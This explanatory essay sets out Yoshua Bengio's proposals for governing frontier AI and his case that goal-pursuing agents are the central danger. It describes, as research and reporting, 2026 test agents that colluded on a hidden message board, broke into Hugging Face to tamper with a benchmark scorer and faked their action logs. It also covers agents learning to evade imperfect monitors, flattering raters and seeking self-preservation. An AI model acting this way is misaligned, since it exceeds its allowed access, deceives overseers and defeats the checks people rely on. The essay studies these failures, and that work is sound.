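# Yoshua Bengio's policy program for advanced AI: liability, licensing, risk assessment and nonprofit development

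## What is Bengio's program for governing advanced AI?

Yoshua Bengio is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples and underlies nearly all current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Since 2023 he has pressed governments to regulate AI. He wants the companies that build the most capable systems to hold a license, carry insurance, report what goes wrong, and satisfy independent experts that a system is safe, both before training it and before releasing it. In 2025 he also launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build a capable AI with no goals of its own.

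Until 2023, Bengio's career was that of a very successful academic. He took his doctorate at McGill University in 1991, did research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and AT&T Bell Laboratories, and returned to Montreal in 1993, where he founded the research institute Mila. According to the biography on his website, he is now the most-cited living scientist in any field. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks with contributions from more than 100 experts.

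Bengio had spoken for years about discrimination by AI systems and about AI weapons, but he pushed aside the thought that humans might lose control of AI. In an open letter to AI researchers in the newsletter *Transformer*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time, because he wanted to go on with work he loved. He changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, and now expected it in a few years to a couple of decades. The method behind the new chatbots was not revolutionary, he said, but he had not expected it to gain so much ability from more data and computing power.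 He was most troubled that human-level AI could arrive within five years, since scientists and regulators would probably need longer to prepare. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he changed course out of love for his children, not fear.

### The basic terms

Bengio aims his proposals at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper on OpenAI's website, instead defines frontier models as those capable enough that they could pose severe risks to public safety. A model that led the field last year can fall outside the first definition and still meet the second, because being overtaken doesn't make it safer. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for the closest scrutiny of a small number of systems that companies train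 on billion-dollar supercomputers, and light treatment of small, predictable models and academic research.

An AI agent takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task, while a chatbot answers questions. Turning a chatbot into an agent can be easy. Bengio pointed the senators to AutoGPT, a program that let a question-answering system act on the internet with no person approving each move. He worries more about goal-pursuit, or agency, which means choosing actions for their expected effect on an outcome, because a system that does this may come to treat its human supervisors as an obstacle.

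Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, have been published. A company can cut off a customer or withdraw a model only if it has kept the parameters private. Bengio (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that open-weight models create risks beyond those of closed ones, but that he wanted the world to keep benefiting from them. These models are hard to fit into his program because much of it depends on someone being able to control who uses a system.

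Licenses and risk assessments apply before a dangerous technology causes harm, by requiring an authority's review before anyone may proceed. In the Senate, Bengio compared this to passenger jets, which very few people may fly, and only after a check of their skill and trustworthiness. Liability applies after harm, when an injured person sues and a court orders the company to pay. An article in the legal publication Lawfare explained that the prospect of an expensive judgment still gives a company reason to adopt safer practices in advance. In practice, the regulator decides how much care is enough under a license, and the company decides under liability. The regulator may know less about the system than its maker does, and the company may gamble that an accident will never happen. Compulsory insurance applies both before and after harm, since a developer has to buy the policy first and the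 insurer pays out later.

Since July 2023 Bengio has asked for both liability and regulation, though the balance between them has shifted a good deal. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) complained of commentators on the "technolibertarian right" who reasonably demand that AI companies pay for damage, then use that demand to argue against any other rules.

### How the program grew, 2023–2026

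Bengio's first version of the program was close to a ban. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post of May 22, 2023, he defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He thought systems that act to achieve goals were the most likely to fit this definition. Someone might build one out of malice, or a company or army might give a system a harmless goal and find that it had adopted a harmful instrumental goal, one that helps achieve almost any other goal, such as staying in operation or gaining computing power. His main policy suggestion was that banning powerful systems, "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4", that people give autonomy and agency "would be a good start". GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. He expected rival states to sign a treaty banning them, as Washington and Moscow had negotiated over nuclear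 arms, because the danger would threaten people of every nationality. No such ban followed, and companies now sell agents far more capable than GPT-4. The post also contained the idea behind LawZero. Bengio wrote that the safest AI he could imagine had no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world.

Two months later, on July 25, the ban had given way to a long list. In his Senate testimony Bengio reasoned that an AI can cause major harm only under certain conditions, and that each condition offers governments a point at which to intervene. He named four:

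- access, or who may use and modify a powerful system;
- misalignment, in which a system acts toward ends its developers or users did not intend;
- raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, data and computing power;
- scope of actions, or how much a system can affect the world.

Bengio proposed requiring licenses for companies and people with access to highly capable AI systems. Developers would register any advanced model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. They would document a safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterward. Governments would limit what highly capable systems could do on the internet. They would also strictly regulate or ban training methods known for producing unplanned goals until there was clear evidence that the methods were safe. His example was reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to make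 rewarded behavior more likely.

Only part of Bengio's program depends on his view of AI systems that pursue goals. The rule on reinforcement learning clearly does. Licensing and registration address who has access to AI and how powerful it is, which would matter even if no AI system pursued a goal. He mentioned liability only in passing, as one incentive among others. He also asked for a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries, ideally under nonprofit leadership, to develop defenses against rogue AI.

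The October 2023 paper *Managing AI Risks* developed Bengio's own proposals into a joint position. Its 24 signatories included Hinton, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Science* published a later version in 2024. Bengio and colleagues asked regulators to require model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and to test advanced systems for dangerous capabilities before release. They also wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The joint text was more cautious than Bengio had been alone on licensing and liability. It asked governments to be prepared to license only "exceptionally capable future AI systems", and it held developers responsible only for harms "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". The liability wording is close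 to negligence, the legal standard under which a company is liable only if it took too little care. When the paper was released, Insurance Journal reported that some firms had responded to earlier calls for restraint by warning of compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Russell replied that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do.

Liability became a leading part of Bengio's program in 2024. He told a conference that autumn that governments could change the AI race in two major ways, by requiring transparency and imposing liability, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. He saw both as strengths of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that nearly the whole US technology industry had opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it at the end of September.

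Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero on June 3, 2025. At the launch, LawZero (2025) cited evidence that frontier models were developing deception and self-preservation, and it presented Scientist AI, a planned system that would predict and explain without being trained to bring about outcomes. LawZero's nonprofit status was meant to shield the work from commercial and government pressure. A legislature can more easily accept a demand that developers prove their systems safe if some design might meet it, and the unfinished Scientist AI gave Bengio's political program a candidate, which it had lacked.

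Insurance was the last addition to Bengio's program. According to a *Financial Times* headline on November 6, 2025, he urged governments to force AI firms to buy "nuclear-style insurance", like the catastrophe cover that nuclear operators must hold. He was milder on Bluesky that day, calling liability insurance a potentially excellent market incentive and "an option worth considering". *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says* (Hersey, 2025) reported that Bengio, speaking in London the same day, asked governments to fund research on AI risks and to make developers more open about how they manage them.

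### The demands of September 2026

By the time Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, the argument no longer rested mainly on forecasts. AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer, and he had called the incident a turning point. He spoke first at the meeting, as vice-chair of an independent scientific panel on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). After him came the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue. In the text of the speech, Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, told the members that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. The companies admitted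 that their products posed catastrophic risks, he went on, and offered no convincing technical solution. He then asked for five things:

1. **Safe to train.** Before training a frontier system, its developer must demonstrate to independent experts that the training itself is safe.
2. **Safe to deploy.** The developer must make the same demonstration again before putting the system into use.
3. **Incident reporting.** Developers must monitor their systems and report every security incident, using a shared definition and a shared reporting mechanism.
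4. **Licensing.** Frontier AI should require a license, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do.
5. **Insurance.** Developers should have to carry liability insurance, again as in those industries.

Bengio's 2026 program was stricter than the 2023 texts. Licensing, which the joint paper had reserved for future systems, now applied to frontier AI in general. Insurance went from an option to a requirement in under a year. In 2023 Bengio and his co-authors wanted regulators to look for dangerous capabilities, while in 2026 he wanted developers to show that these capabilities were absent or at least under control. The list no longer included the ban on powerful agents or the limits on reinforcement learning. The first demand may still cover them, since experts who shared Bengio's view could refuse to certify such training as safe, but he did not say so. Nor did he say who would appoint the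 experts, what would count as a demonstration, or whether a developer should pay for harm that no reasonable care would have prevented. Most of the dispute over the program concerns these details, which are hard to cover in a short speech to diplomats.

The UN Security Council did not agree on a response. The United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Two weeks later, Bengio wrote in his open letter that he did not believe sufficient regulation was on track to arrive in time, even though AI companies were asking for it. He urged researchers who put safety first to leave those companies.

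In the speech, Bengio gave three reasons for international cooperation: catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists; concentration of power; and loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), written the previous December, lists much the same risks: chaos from weak actors, domination by strong ones and loss of control to rogue AIs. So goal-pursuit is not his only reason for wanting rules. Someone who expects AI agents always to do what their makers intend can still want to require a license for a model that could help a terrorist design a pathogen.

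Concentration of power is a more awkward reason for licensing, because licensing may make it worse by leaving frontier AI to a few approved firms. Bengio recognized this in 2023 and proposed requiring a substantial fraction of license holders to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-interest objectives. With loss of control, the harm comes instead from the AI system's own conduct, and the case for guarding against it depends on how an AI could come to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

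## Why does Bengio see AI that pursues goals as the central danger?

Bengio thinks an AI system can become dangerous by being very good at reaching a goal that differs slightly from the one people had in mind, even if the system is neither malicious nor conscious. In his 2023 post on rogue AI, he defined an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, tries to achieve them and can act accordingly. Those goals may be subgoals of a task that a person assigned, so a system can fit the definition without ever refusing an order. He claimed that a superintelligent system of this kind, one smarter than humans across the board, would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.

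### From an ordinary goal to a rogue system

Bengio begins by separating goals from competence. In his Senate testimony, he illustrated the distinction with a contract in which Company A hires Company B. The contract sets out what A wants, and B's skill determines how well it can deliver. B may get much better at its work without the contract improving. In the same way, AI researchers can make a system more capable without bringing its goals closer to what people want. A user can also replace a harmless goal, such as summarizing a report, with a harmful one, such as producing disinformation, just by changing the instructions.

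In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio responded to people who doubt that goals can be fully separated from intelligence and hope that a basic instruction not to harm humans would survive any other changes. He granted that most people cannot easily switch off a trait like compassion, but said that a minority manage to ignore it. He added that AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, which is how they can build a program that only tries to win at Go.

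The contract also shows why it is so hard to state a goal properly. No contract can list every circumstance that might arise, so Company B can follow the wording, exploit the gaps and leave A without what it paid for. Bengio told the senators that the 2016 Nobel Prize in Economics went to work on this problem, and he thinks designing a goal for an AI is much like writing a contract. Company B may know exactly what A meant and still stick to the wording. In the same way, a very intelligent AI might understand what people want and act otherwise, so Bengio rejects the idea that its understanding would make it safe.

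Bengio's longest example is the corporation. Society wants companies to supply useful goods without doing harm, but that is hard to write down as an instruction, so it tells them to maximize profit within the law. Bengio pointed out that companies then look for loopholes, lobby to change the laws, and sometimes pollute and pay the fine because it is smaller than the profit. He likened the lobbying to wireheading, a term from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to send pleasure directly into its brain, and kept pressing until it starved. An AI system might likewise find a way to secure its reward directly, making what its designers wanted secondary. OpenAI described a small version of this problem in December 2016 in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, where a badly specified reward led an agent in a boat game to put collecting reward ahead of every other measure of success.

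Bengio thinks today's training methods give AI systems goals that nobody chose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of September 11, 2026, he divided training into two stages. First, a model learns to imitate an enormous quantity of human writing. People pursuing goals of their own wrote that text, so the patterns that the model reproduces carry those goals along. Then comes reinforcement learning, which he split into three regimes:

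- training in reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers on problems that someone can check;
- agentic training, which rewards it for completing tasks with software tools or by dealing with people;
- alignment training, which rewards it for behavior that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems predict they would approve of.

Alignment training is supposed to correct the other two, but it rewards a model for winning approval without specifying what deserves approval, so the model can succeed by deceiving or flattering the raters. Most chatbot users have encountered this flattery, because answers that tell people what they want to hear often score better than true ones. The rewards only adjust the network during training, but according to Bengio, the system keeps behaving afterward as if they were still coming.

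Almost any goal then leads to instrumental goals such as staying switched on, because an AI that is switched off cannot finish its task. Learning about the world and gaining control over it also help with almost any task. In the testimony, Bengio described a system that concludes it must stay on to do what it was told, and a person who then tries to turn it off. In the 2023 post, he imagined people asking an AI to fix climate change without saying clearly enough what counts as harm. The AI designs a virus that kills much of the population, since humans are the main obstacle.

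The more capable an AI is, the more harm any gap between its intended goal and its actual goal can do. A larger model trained for longer is better at finding the actions that best serve its goal, including actions that nobody thought to forbid. Bengio argued that small differences in aims between people rarely end in disaster because most people have comparable abilities, and many weak people can join together against a strong one. He expects no such balance between humans and a much more capable AI. Developers usually close a loophole only after someone has exploited it, and with a superhuman system they may get only a few chances to do so.

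Bengio accepted in 2023 that goal-pursuing AI would not inevitably cause harm and that researchers might learn to align it well, but he said they had not yet learned how. He also expected competition to make things worse. Companies fighting for market share and armies preparing for cyberwar may find that their systems work better with more autonomy, and other developers will copy the successful designs.

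Some of these steps have much better support than others. Developers have watched trained systems exploit badly written rewards for a decade, and chatbot users often encounter flattery. The step from there to self-preservation and the pursuit of control is less secure. Bengio advises predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do, which works only to the extent that the agents resemble one.

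### Four conditions for major harm

A hypothetical agent shows how the four conditions Bengio named in the Senate (access, misalignment, raw intellectual power and scope of actions) combine to cause harm.

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to shorten waiting times for surgery, and measures the agent's success by the average number of days that patients on the list have waited. The average falls fastest if the patients who have waited longest leave the list, so the agent starts marking their referrals as incomplete, which nobody intended. A weak agent would do this clumsily, and a clerk would notice within a day. A stronger one works out which referrals no doctor will look at again, and alters the figures that go to the auditors because the monthly audit would restore the missing patients. The damage also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it can only suggest a schedule,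 the clerk rejects the odd suggestions. If it can edit records and write to patients across thirty hospitals, thousands of people may lose their operations before the first complaint reaches a manager.

Bengio gave the senators his policies as a single list. The table sorts the main ones by the condition that each would change.

| Condition | Policies in the 2023 testimony | Effect on the hospital agent |
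|---|---|---|
| Access | Licenses for companies and people with access to highly capable systems; no access to the source code or trained parameters of the most capable models without a license; screening for dangerous requests | The contractor would need a license to change the agent |
| Misalignment | A documented safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterward; independent audits; strict rules or bans on reinforcement learning until there is clear evidence of safety | An auditor could check what the agent does when it cannot shorten the list honestly |
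| Raw intellectual power | Registration of models above a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them; records of the size and scope of datasets; ethics review boards in laboratories | The state would know that a model this capable exists |
| Scope of actions | Limits on the use of the internet and specialized tools; email and social media accounts tied to an identified person | The agent could suggest changes, but a clerk would have to make them |

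This scheme lets governments act before anyone has solved alignment. If the hospital agent can only make suggestions, its bad goal matters much less. But Bengio used "misalignment" broadly in the testimony, to cover systems that act against society's values as well as those that act against their operators' intentions. An agent can cause harm without being misaligned in the second, narrower sense. If the contractor had taken a bribe and told the agent to drop those patients, the agent would have done what its user intended. The license, the registration and the limits on editing records would have mattered just as much, but an audit for hidden goals would have found nothing.

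### The attack on Hugging Face

The strongest evidence for Bengio's argument so far comes from the summer of 2026. On July 8, OpenAI began experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break into target programs through a specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken in the specified way.

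OpenAI later let three outside researchers study what happened: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had impossible tasks. They divided up the search for a general way to cheat, with a few agents assigning work to hundreds of others. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face and ran their own code on its servers. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

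According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents' written reasoning shows that their most common motive for joining the Hugging Face break-in was to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They usually weren't trying to steal the answers to their tasks. They also experimented with faking the record of their own actions, and at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained small fakes. These efforts were aimed at the scorer and only rarely at deceiving people, but they could also have misled the investigators, who had to work from the same records.

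The instructions in this case limited each agent to the specified weakness and included a warning that any other method would fail. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined anyway. The contract comparison explains this poorly, because it concerns what the parties leave unwritten, and these instructions had no such gap. Bengio has since offered a better explanation in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026), written with Tony Metger and Kevin Baum. The paper analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

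Suppose an AI agent earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 for each detected violation. It cannot complete the task without breaking a rule, so obeying earns nothing. Cheating works 80 percent of the time, which adds 8 points on average, and the monitor catches a quarter of the cheating, which subtracts 5. Cheating therefore earns 3 points more on average than obeying, and reinforcement learning will make it more common. If the monitor caught half the cheating, the agent would lose 2 points on average by cheating, and training would discourage it. But further training may also make the agent better at evading the monitor, and if the detection rate falls below 40 percent, cheating again earns more than obeying.

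An agent trained this way comes to treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want. Bengio, Metger and Baum doubt that alignment training can fix this, because an agent that can tell alignment training apart from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. Similarly, a chatbot may explain a safety rule correctly while an agent built on the same model breaks it. The three researchers think better monitors would help but would also start a contest between monitors and agents learning to evade them, in which a single failure by the monitors might be too many. They argue that with a safe method, more training would make the AI safer.

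Their analysis shows that reward training could produce agents like those at OpenAI, but not that it did. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question either, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, attributed the incident to a combination of a misaligned goal, capability and a permissive environment. This explanation closely matches his four conditions, with the environment covering both what the agents could reach and what nobody stopped them from doing.

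### Is "goal" more than shorthand?

Many people object to describing software as if it had intentions. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures important issues, though he still found the incidents worrying. Bengio partly agrees. He wrote that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument does not depend on AI systems having experiences. After reinforcement learning, a system acts as though the rewarded results were its aims, and he finds this description useful for predicting what the system will do. He added that the description does not excuse the companies, which chose to build AI this way.

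Describing AI agents as reward-seeking is useful only if it predicts what they do, and the Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence that it does. Reward-seeking predicts cheating on impossible tasks, and the agents cheated. According to Bengio, it also predicts cooperation whenever agents have overlapping goals. Yet some agents took risks that made their own failure almost certain, and a few ended their own runs, to gather information that would help others cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score or survival should not do that. Several explanations are possible. The agents that took these risks often had little budget left, or had already done something that they expected would disqualify them. One researcher pointed out to Wijk and colleagues that the agents had received some training in collaboration. The agents also generally tended to help their "peers", which they may have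 picked up from human text. But these explanations were all proposed after the incident, and a theory that can explain both self-preservation and self-sacrifice in hindsight is little help in predicting what the next agents will do.

Arepo, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong who disclaims expertise in the field, makes a similar complaint in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026). "Instrumental convergence" usually means the idea that most goals lead to the same instrumental goals. Arepo argues that its definition has always been too unclear to yield real predictions, and cites how people applied it to the Hugging Face attack as an example. The criticism applies more strongly to Bengio's forecasts about survival and control than to his account of reward, since reward training gives a much more specific reason to expect cheating.

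Researchers have begun to test whether "goal" can mean something more definite. OpenAI's alignment blog defined reward-seeking as a model forming a picture of its grader, the system that scores it, and adjusting its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Partly trained versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research devised an experiment to detect the trait, using versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained each version on invented documents that taught it that its grader favored one thing and some other authority, such as the user or the law, favored another. Then they compared whose preferences the versions followed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the LessWrong author vigji, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before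 and after reinforcement learning, and found that the training had not made it a reward-seeker.

One failed replication on one model is only weak evidence against the original result. But it does suggest that reinforcement learning need not always produce an AI that pursues its reward, and that this tendency may vary between models. Such variation would help Bengio's program, because independent experts could measure the tendency before approving a system. It would also weaken the case for treating every form of reinforcement learning as dangerous.

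### Security failure or misaligned goal?

OpenAI could have prevented the attack with better security. Its agents could communicate through shared internal software, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's servers had a flaw the agents could exploit. A human intruder would have used the same openings. On this view, preventing such attacks requires better security and no theory of machine goals.

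*Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to the year's incidents, shows that it is hard to choose between explanations because the record fits both in each comparison. Reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward without doing the intended task, explains much of the Hugging Face case. So does the strain between a goal and the permitted means of reaching it, which was severe for agents with impossible tasks. The remedies differ, since the second explanation suggests addressing the blocked legitimate route as well as the reward. Incidents involving Anthropic's models and tests by the UK AI Security Institute look more like the result of unclear permission and failures in the software around a model.

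The incident alone cannot prove that goal pursuit is the central danger, but weak security doesn't fully explain it either. The security controls had to hold against thousands of capable agents whose training and tasks led them to keep looking for a way through. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Bengio made a similar point in 2023 about air gapping, which means cutting a system off from the outside world. He wrote that an isolated AI still has to communicate with its operators and may influence them. Companies also make money by deploying systems widely, and isolation fails if someone steals or leaks the model's parameters.

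He gave a similar answer to people who propose simply unplugging a dangerous system. It may gain power too fast or too quietly for anyone to act, it may have copied itself elsewhere, and people who depend on its services may resist switching it off. Better security would still reduce the number of incidents whatever the agents' goals are, and Bengio counts air gapping as a possible part of the solution.

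### Defense by other AI systems

If most AI systems are safe, the safe ones could find a rogue AI's intrusions and repair the damage, and they would outnumber it. Some supporters of open models argue that restricting access would leave fewer safe systems to do this. Bengio agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AI systems of comparable intelligence would help. He would restrict only superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe.

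Bengio's main worry is that someone might find a better algorithm, run it with the computing power and data that companies already have, and suddenly get a system far more capable than any of the defenders. Having many defenders would not help much then, though they have a much better chance if progress is gradual. He compared the people in charge of such a system to people holding dynamite, and wanted a committee to decide what to ask of it first.

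Defense by AI also requires defenders that don't share the fault, and the Hugging Face incident makes that hard to assume. During the main phase of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. These agents had the same kind of task and mostly ran on the same model, so they are a poor guide to how a system that Hugging Face might use to guard its servers would behave. But the investigators had a similar problem. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out.

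In 2023 Bengio suggested that an international organization might develop a safe superhuman AI to protect people from rogue ones, though he called this approach tricky. LawZero's Scientist AI is his attempt at a system that could provide such protection, and it is meant to avoid the same danger by having no goals of its own.

### Dropping the premise

Since so much of this is disputed, it matters how far Bengio's proposals depend on it. One test is to drop the premise that AI systems come to pursue goals nobody gave them, and see whether each proposal is still justified. Under this test, AI agents remain as capable as they are now. They still make mistakes, and people can still give them terrible instructions, but they don't acquire hidden aims, resist correction or knowingly cheat.

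Bengio supplied the means for a rough estimate of what remains, in a poll that he designed for experts. It asks for four probabilities, on the assumption that regulation does not change. P<sub>A</sub> is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. P<sub>B</sub> is the chance that someone would then deliberately instruct it to do something catastrophic. P<sub>C</sub> is the chance that someone would instruct it in a way that made it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P<sub>D</sub> is the chance that existing defenses would protect us. The overall risk is then approximately

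P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

The part in square brackets is the chance of at least one of the two dangerous instructions, if they are independent. If, for illustration, P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>D</sub> are 50 percent and P<sub>B</sub> and P<sub>C</sub> are 20 percent, the risk is 9 percent. Dropping the premise sets P<sub>C</sub> to zero and lowers the risk to 5 percent, which is still far more than most people would accept. But if the chance of deliberate misuse, P<sub>B</sub>, is only 2 percent, dropping the premise lowers the risk from about 5.4 percent to 0.5 percent. The formula covers only catastrophes, so it leaves out ordinary harms such as the hospital's lost patients, which may justify a rule on their own.

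A proposal can therefore pass the test and still become much less urgent if misuse is unlikely. Some proposals would pass in a different form, with assessors looking for dangerous uses instead of hidden goals. The restriction on reinforcement learning is the most likely to fail, because Bengio justified it to the senators only by the risk of emergent goals.

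## Should AI agents be restricted before the danger is proven?

Bengio thinks AI agents should be restricted before the danger is proven. In his Senate testimony, he acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks, but said the possible damage was great enough for him to lean toward prudence. He argues that when a harm could be severe and irreversible, governments should act before anyone has proved that it will happen, and that developers should bear the burden of proving their systems safe because they create the risk. Both ideas are part of the precautionary principle, which Bengio and his co-authors invoked by name in the 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI.

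### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy, where people have used the name for rules of very different strength. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A government that accepts this weak version can still decide that a particular measure costs too much. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, went further by calling for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out. The strongest versions forbid the activity until someone has shown that it is harmless.

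Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Years of testing protect people from a new drug's side effects, but other people may die of the disease while they wait. Closing nuclear plants removes the risk of a meltdown but may mean burning more coal. If every choice carries some risk of serious harm, a rule against taking such risks cannot help anyone choose. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice only one of the risks, usually the more vivid one. Banning AI agents also carries risks, since it could delay a vaccine that they would have helped to design.

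Sunstein accepted the weak version of the precautionary principle, and in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed a separate rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this rule, governments may focus on avoiding the worst outcome, as long as they take into account the cost and any new dangers they create. Bengio's program fits the rule fairly well, since he would restrict only highly capable systems, mainly to prevent harm on an enormous scale. It is still disputed whether loss of control is such a catastrophe, and whether Bengio has weighed the dangers of restraint as carefully as those of going ahead.

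Some recent rhetoric goes further than Bengio's program. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, this is the position that Sunstein attacked. Nobody can show that a new model carries zero risk, or that the world would be free of catastrophic risk without it.

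### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens while the evidence is inconclusive, as two American cases show. In 1960 a drug company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe, which the company could not supply. She did not have to prove that it was harmful. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. With asbestos, the law required the regulator to justify a ban. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, long after doctors knew that asbestos caused cancer. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail.

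Bengio wants governments to treat frontier AI as the drug reviewer Frances Kelsey treated thalidomide, withholding approval until the developer shows it is safe. He asked US senators to ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe", to use criminal law against the development of dangerous capabilities, and to aim for more scrutiny than the drug, transport or nuclear industries receive. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, nobody would let it take off. It is also more practical to put the burden of proof on developers, because they start with the model, the training records and the staff who know how it works, and regulators don't.

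Deciding who must prove safety doesn't settle how much proof is enough. Bengio has asked at various times for clear evidence, for a convincing case and for a demonstration to independent experts. In his Security Council speech, he said that companies must prove to the public that their products will not be dangerous. The standard in medicine, one of his models, is lower. Regulators approve drugs with known and sometimes fatal side effects when trials show that the benefits outweigh them. If "safe" meant that no expert could imagine a way for a system to cause disaster, no frontier model would pass, and the requirement would amount to the ban that Bengio proposed in May 2023. Nearly all of them would pass if it meant only that a model was no more dangerous than those already on sale.

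Altman's standard sounds close to Bengio's. He told the Council that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. The two could still disagree about almost every model, because a company and an outside expert may judge the same case very differently.

### Limits on training and on action

Two of Bengio's 2023 proposals directly concern agents: strict rules or bans on reinforcement learning, and limits on what highly capable systems may do online or with specialized tools. The limits would apply whatever the systems' goals were. He pointed out that an AI in charge of powerful weapons can do far more damage than one in charge of a building's heating. He also wanted to tie email and social media accounts to identified people, so that an AI could not quickly take over many accounts.

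Limits on what AI agents can do make sense even if AI systems never acquire goals of their own. An agent can delete a hospital's records because it misunderstood an instruction, and an obedient agent can help a thief. The only justification for the rule on reinforcement learning is the risk that AI systems will acquire such goals. In 2023, the rule might have steered the industry away from the method. Leading developers have since made it a standard part of training, both for reasoning and for using software tools, so the rule would now stop nearly all frontier development.

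Restricting AI agents would also hold back alignment research. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to give answers that people prefer. Human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. Companies now use similar training to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Bengio doubts that this training can make agents safe, but that does not mean they would be safer without it.

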